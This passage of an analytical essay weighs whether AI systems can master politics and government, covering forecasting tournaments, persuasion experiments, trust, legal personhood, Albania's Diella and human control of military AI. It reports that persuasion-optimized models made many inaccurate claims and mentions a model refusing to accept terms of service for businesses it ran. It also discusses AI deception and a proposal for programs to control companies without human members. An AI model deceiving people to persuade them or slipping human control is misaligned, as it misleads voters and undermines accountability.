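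The tournaments do not isolate politics, because their questions also covered business, science and sport. One asked how many cars Tesla would deliver. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Some of ForecastBench's questions also come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that no forecaster with enough results to test, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten that price. Much of the accuracy of both people and machines on these questions may therefore come from the traders.

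### Forecasting threats to American democracy

Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compares forecasts by 568 political scientists, by Metaculus users and by three AI systems of events that would damage American democracy. The political scientists' forecasts had been too pessimistic in past years, so the researchers also calculated a version corrected for this. Most of the questions were still open, so it is too early to rank the forecasters, but some of their disagreements are revealing.

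One Metaculus question was whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post by the end of 2026. The site's users put the probability at 7 percent. Two AI systems put it at 99 and 100 percent because they had found that it had already happened. Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed to run for Congress less than six months after leaving active duty, which counted under the question's detailed rules. Metaculus then settled the question as "yes".

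The systems could also be confidently wrong, or at least unconvincing, about what had happened. One gave a 98 percent chance that some state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while Metaculus users gave 3 percent. The researchers did not find the system's evidence strong enough to recommend settling the question.

Thorough reading explains the Lacore forecast better than political judgement does. On questions about 2027 and 2028, where nothing relevant could have happened yet, the typical AI forecast was much closer to that of the Metaculus users, with a correlation of 0.88 compared with 0.30 for the open questions about 2025 and 2026. The AIs mostly reached the same estimates for the later years without whatever sense of the future the Metaculus users had got from living in a society.

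Every forecaster in these studies also answered questions someone else had written, each with a date and a rule for settling it. Berlin's statesman has to notice for himself that a minor dispute in a distant province is about to matter. Tetlock's method cannot measure this skill, because a question about the province already draws attention to it.

### Changing people's minds

Politicians also need to persuade, and a language model can do this without sharing its audience's experience. It can change miners' opinions even though it cannot honestly tell them, as a candidate who has worked in a mine can, that it knows what they want.

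*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Adapting the argument to the individual and using larger models had smaller effects. The most effective methods worked by having the model supply a lot of information quickly, which requires little of the insight into other people that Berlin's statesman uses to get his way.

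The version published in *Science* in December 2025 reports that a model optimized for persuasion moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. In a follow-up a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of ordinary conversations remained.

The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. About 30 percent of the claims by the model optimized for persuasion were inaccurate. This does not show that false claims persuade better than true ones, because a model that has to produce more facts per minute may run out of accurate ones. But a politician has to face the same voters and colleagues again, and some of them will have checked her claims. An experiment that ends after one conversation, or after a month, does not measure how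 much being caught would harm her.

Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to change. In "Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues" (*Nature*, 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The shift towards Harris was about four times the effect of typical video advertisements in earlier elections. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. The models mostly used facts and evidence, and in all three countries the models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

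Skilled human persuaders no longer seem to have an advantage over AI in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. However, debaters are at their best when speaking to an audience that can see them. A candidate at a public meeting also benefits from people's reactions to each other, which are missing from a private exchange of messages.

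These results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction, because the experiments measured opinions and the prediction was about people acting against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticized earlier tests for the same reason. In some, people only had to say whether they believed a claim, and in others the most they could lose was a £20 bonus that went to charity, which people often give to anyway. Telling a researcher that you now support a tax is also much easier than paying it. A good test would ask people to give up something they wanted to keep, though researchers could ethically do this only with small losses.

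### Whether models represent civic roles

Political speech also depends on who is speaking. Ceresa and Ceresa give the example of a fight at a school, after which a teacher has to record what happened and the principal has to decide on a punishment that the district's rules allow. They argue that language models tend to blur such roles, and they looked for evidence inside three small open models.

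To measure "role", the researchers gave each model 100 everyday situations, such as a neighbour losing a spouse, and asked it to respond once as a "communal" person and once as an "independent" one. They recorded the model's internal activity each time as a list of numbers, subtracted one list from the other for each situation, and calculated the main direction of the differences. They then gave the model 35 new situations without either word and measured where its activity fell along that direction. A score of 1 marks the communal end and 0 the independent end, but scores can fall outside this range. They measured honesty similarly, by contrasting it with dishonesty.

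| Model | Honesty | Role: communal or independent | Role: communal or individual | Responsibility: obligated or independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | 0.707 | −0.047 | 0.082 | 0.219 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.728 | 0.008 | 0.291 | 0.052 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 0.905 | −0.039 | 0.376 | −0.176 |

Ceresa and Ceresa conclude that developers have trained models to represent honesty but not civic roles. The comparison is weaker than it looks from the numbers. A well-trained model should lean away from dishonesty because it is a fault, but it has no such reason to lean away from independence, since a good citizen may be both communal and independent. Ceresa and Ceresa also deliberately left institutions and workplaces out of their situations, so a model that treats a dropped glove as a matter between two individuals may still accurately represent what a judge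 or a principal is allowed to do.

The scores also depend on the choice of words. Llama 3's role score was not meaningfully better than Llama 2's when the alternative was "independent", but it was much higher when the alternative was "individual". Ceresa and Ceresa acknowledge that they measured internal representations rather than behaviour, and that larger models may differ. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024 and are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Llama 3 was newer than Llama 2 but had fewer parameters, so comparing the two cannot show what happens as models grow. A more direct test would be to ask current models to advise the teacher and the principal, and have school officials mark the answers.

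### Building a coalition

Politicians who forecast well and argue well may still get nothing done. Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, gives the example of supplying clean water to a poor city. Engineers already know what a good water system looks like, but residents do not want to pay more for water, union members fear for their jobs, shopkeepers do not want the street dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs make money by reselling water. Fukuyama thinks a superintelligent machine might understand all this and still have no way of overcoming these obstacles.

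He is too pessimistic about the planning. A system that understood these interests could suggest raising prices gradually, guaranteeing the workers' jobs and digging up one street at a time. But somebody would have to offer these terms, and the union would accept a guarantee only from someone it expected to keep it. Reaching such a deal depends partly on who holds office, and partly on skills that the forecasting and persuasion experiments did not test, such as bringing together people who want different things and keeping them together after one of them gets a better offer. Cicero made alliances in Diplomacy, but its allies had no voters to answer to. Payne's models never made a concession in his nuclear crises, which gives some reason to doubt that such systems would yield when they should.

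The American Civil Rights Act of 1964 shows how these skills work together. Southern Democrats were blocking the bill in the Senate, and its supporters needed 67 votes to end the debate, so they had to win over Republicans. The Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, wanted limits on the federal government's power to enforce the law. The bill's supporters accepted many of his changes but kept the ban on segregation in hotels and restaurants, and they let him take much of the credit. The Senate voted 71 to 29 to end the debate.

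To make such a deal, a leader has to estimate how many votes each concession would gain and lose. These estimates are conditional forecasts, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI. They are also hard to score, for people as well as machines, because only one of the alternatives happens. For example, a leader who gives up a clause and wins does not find out whether she could have won while keeping it.

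## Authority, trust and accountability

Acting in economics, war and politics often requires standing, which a system has only if other people accept it in a role. Even a system that could have predicted exactly how many votes each change to the Civil Rights Act would gain or lose could not have cast any of the 71 Senate votes that ended the debate. Showing that machines predict and choose well would therefore not refute this version of the argument that mastering these fields requires a human body and human experience.

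### Knowledge without standing

A company's lawyer may understand a contract better than the chief executive who signs it, but her own signature does not bind the company unless it has authorized her to sign. Similarly, a 17-year-old American who understands every clause of a car loan can usually cancel it, because most states do not hold minors to such contracts.

Military authority also comes from holding an office. When President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur as commander in Korea in April 1951, soldiers no longer had to obey MacArthur, even though he knew as much about the war as before.

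In the US House of Representatives, the delegate from Washington, D.C. can introduce bills, speak in debates and vote in committees, but cannot vote on whether a bill passes. A delegate who has served for decades may know far more about a bill than a new member who votes on it.

The lawyer, the general and the delegate all have bodies, human lives and plenty of knowledge. They lack only other people's recognition, which Searle thinks all institutional facts depend on. A human life is therefore not enough to give someone standing, but it might still be necessary.

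### Why a blush might matter

People are reluctant to give power to anyone whose promises they doubt, and having a body may make a person's promises easier to believe. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions commit people to actions that would not otherwise benefit them. Jason Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, explains that guilt can stop a person from cheating even when they would gain from it, and anger can make a person punish a cheat even at a loss to themselves. Others benefit from knowing who has these feelings, and Frank thought they could tell because emotions are hard to fake.

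An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Half of an investor's possible partners are honest. An honest partner earns her 50 and a cheat costs her 100, so she should accept a partner only if the probability p that he is honest satisfies

50p − 100(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 2/3

With no other information, p is 1/2 and she should refuse everyone. Now suppose that 80 percent of honest people look sincere when they make a promise, but only 20 percent of cheats do. The probability that a sincere-looking partner is honest is

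(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

so she can accept him. If cheats learn to look sincere as often as honest people do, the probability falls back to 1/2, and honest people lose their partners too. An AI avatar that can display any expression has the same problem, even if the system behind it would keep every promise.

Grace (2026) argues in *When will AI surpass us at being limited?* that people earn trust partly through what they cannot do. Most people cannot fully control their faces. Someone who has been kind for five years would find it hard to become a different person, and an ordinary accountant could not hack a client's accounts. An AI system that lies smoothly, switches personas and hacks well is harder to trust because of those abilities.

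People can also be punished. A minister who breaks her word may lose her seat, and a soldier who disobeys may go to prison. A prison sentence would not punish a language model, and deleting one copy of it leaves the others running.

### What can replace a blush

People respond to each other's faces. *Facial Regulation During Dyadic Interaction* reviews experiments in which people gave more money to partners who smiled in a photograph and cooperated less with players who promised to cooperate but showed more negative expressions.

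Faces may not deserve this much attention. In 1993 Frank and two colleagues reported that people who had talked for half an hour could predict better than chance who would cheat them in a game. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* contradicts that finding. Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024), in *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced*, also found that photographs helped little. Jason Collins points out that many psychopaths appear trustworthy, and suggests that damage to their reputations may do more to deter cheats. Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, reject the game theory behind Frank's account and ask how much of the account holds without it.

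A partner's actions can also matter more than his expressions. *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation* (de Melo and Terada, 2020) reports that in a repeated game, a generous player's expressions affected how much others cooperated, but an extortionate player's expressions made no difference.

Companies have had to earn trust without having bodies. Edward Thurlow, an 18th-century Lord Chancellor of England, reportedly complained that a company had "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". But people now lend companies large sums because they can read audited accounts, demand security for a loan and sue. An AI system could offer similar assurances, such as a public record of its past deals and a deposit that the other side keeps if it defaults. Under present law, however, only a person or an organization can own that deposit.

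A leader's character is harder to replace as a basis for trust, because a developer can change a model overnight, and in Touchent's nuclear scenarios some models' advice changed with the language they reasoned in. But a buyer can test one fixed version of a model thousands of times before relying on it, which no voter can do with a candidate. These tests are informative only if the model behaves the same way outside them.

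People already let machines fly aircraft and handle their cash, which the philosopher Annette Baier would have called reliance rather than trust. In "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), she noted that Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept late one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them. A supplier who wants to be paid on time needs only this kind of reliance. Allies need more, because a treaty may last for decades and nobody can test in advance how a partner will behave in a war that neither side expected.

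### Who is bound when a program makes a deal

GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service for the businesses it ran, though lawyers have largely settled whether a program can form a contract. Forty-nine American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, drafted in 1999. Under it, two programs can form a contract even if no human knew about the deal or reviewed its terms. The parties are the people or companies that use the programs, which the act's official commentary describes as tools.

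In 2017 a trading program on a Singapore exchange sold the cryptocurrency ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price, after a fault at the exchange left almost no other offers available. The exchange cancelled the trades, but Singapore's highest court held in 2020 that it had no right to do so. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what the programmer had known, because the program itself had no knowledge in the legal sense.

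Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

An AI system can negotiate and conclude a binding contract, but it cannot be a party to one because it is not a legal person. Legislatures decide who or what counts as a legal person, and they do not always require a body or understanding. Companies have no bodies but are routinely parties to contracts, and New Zealand has made the Whanganui River a legal person, with two people to speak for it, although the river understands nothing. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against giving that status to AI.

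The American law professor Shawn Bayern has proposed a way around such rules. Someone could set up a company whose founding agreement requires it to do whatever a certain program decides, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would allow this. If courts did, the program would control property and contracts without being a legal person itself.

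### Albania's AI minister

Albania appears to have gone further. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a chatbot called Diella would become a minister and make public tenders free of corruption. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that a state agency built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Diella appeared on screens in parliament as a woman in traditional dress. Fortune (2025) reported that it defended its role by saying it was "not here to replace people, but to help them".

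Diella is not legally a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's decree on the new cabinet did not list it, and that the constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. The decree instead made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, concluded that Diella was "not really part of the government". Diella's speech to parliament nevertheless described it as "constitutional".

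Diella's planned powers were modest too. The Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes a system that would help draft the terms of a tender, set price limits and check bidders' documents, with a human expert reviewing its recommendations at every stage. In October 2025, DW found no evidence that Diella had any real part in decisions.

Nobody can bribe Diella, because it has no bank account or relatives. This is an advantage of not living a human life, but the people who build and maintain Diella can still take bribes. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that developed it is under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. The allegation does not concern the chatbot's own decisions, but it shows that honest tenders still depend on the people who control the software.

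Rama told the United Nations in September 2026 that his government had created Diella partly to make the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). He is formally accountable for everything Diella does, but voters could blame him for a rigged tender only if they could find out who had set its terms. McCarthy Tétrault says the system is designed to record how each decision is made, which would help if outsiders could read the record. DW reported that the government had released no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. One expert quoted in Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* worried that people would treat the machine as perfect and its decisions as beyond challenge.

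### Human control of military decisions

Governments may also choose to withhold authority from machines. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

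The public knows of this agreement from Bessent's remarks. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes the one line about the AI talks in China's official account. That line calls for AI to be "always under human control" but does not mention military decisions. Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

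Bessent's wording leaves unclear which decisions he meant. He first spoke of "any" military decisions, which would include shooting down a single drone, and then of "major military actions", which would not. "Involved" is also vague. An officer who has to approve 100 targets in an hour has 36 seconds for each, and may do little more than agree with the machine.

A narrower agreement from November 2024 is better documented. Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that this appeared in a White House statement and was echoed in an official Chinese summary. For a promise between states, a written record is worth more than a sincere expression. Trump and Xi could watch each other's faces in Shenzhen, but other governments and the two leaders' own successors have little more than Bessent's account to go on.

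People can have good reason to want a human decision-maker even if a machine would make better decisions. If a system identified targets more accurately than any officer, a country might still want someone whom a court could try for an unlawful attack. Its enemies would also want to know whether a threat came from the government or from a software error.

### Influence without office

People have often shaped events without holding the office needed to act on their ideas. Edward House held no government post when Woodrow Wilson sent him to negotiate with European leaders during the First World War. Theodore Sorensen, John F. Kennedy's speechwriter, helped draft the letter to Khrushchev that helped resolve the Cuban missile crisis, but only Kennedy had the authority to send it.

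An AI system could have the same kind of influence, especially since models now argue more persuasively in writing than expert debaters. It may not need to persuade anyone openly. Brojka (2026), in *AI in public Procurement*, notes that Albania has used AI to translate its legislation and bring it into line with European Union law. Rama also announced 83 AI assistants for his party's members of parliament. Although these assistants cannot vote, what they include in a summary could influence how a member votes.

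If officials accept nearly everything a system recommends, its influence starts to work like authority. In *Albania's AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. Legally, the official who signs is still in charge. But an official who cannot check the advice has little control over it, and the system suffers nothing if the advice is bad.

An adviser can also lose influence more easily than an official can lose office. Wilson fell out with House at the Paris peace conference in 1919 and stopped listening to him. An adviser may also be unable to reach the person in charge. At the battle of Ligny in June 1815, the Prussian commander, Gebhard von Blücher, was trapped under his dead horse. His chief of staff, August von Gneisenau, took over and ordered the army to retreat north, which kept it close enough to help Wellington win at Waterloo two days later.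 A system that gave the same advice would have been useless unless the other officers had agreed to take orders from it. They might have agreed if Blücher had told them to beforehand.

A person or system can master a field, in the sense of predicting and choosing well, without having influence or authority. Acting effectively does require authority, but someone else can hold it. Clausewitz spent much of his career as a staff officer and teacher and never held a major independent command, yet it would be odd to say he had not mastered war. Similarly, a system that wrote the Federal Reserve's 132-word announcement and predicted how markets would react could have mastered that part of monetary policy, even though the announcement would have no effect until the committee adopted it.

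Depending on someone else's authority is still a limitation, and it is greater for a machine than for a human adviser. An adviser whose minister loses office can run for parliament herself, but a machine, however well it understands the voters, cannot do so in any country that reserves seats for humans.
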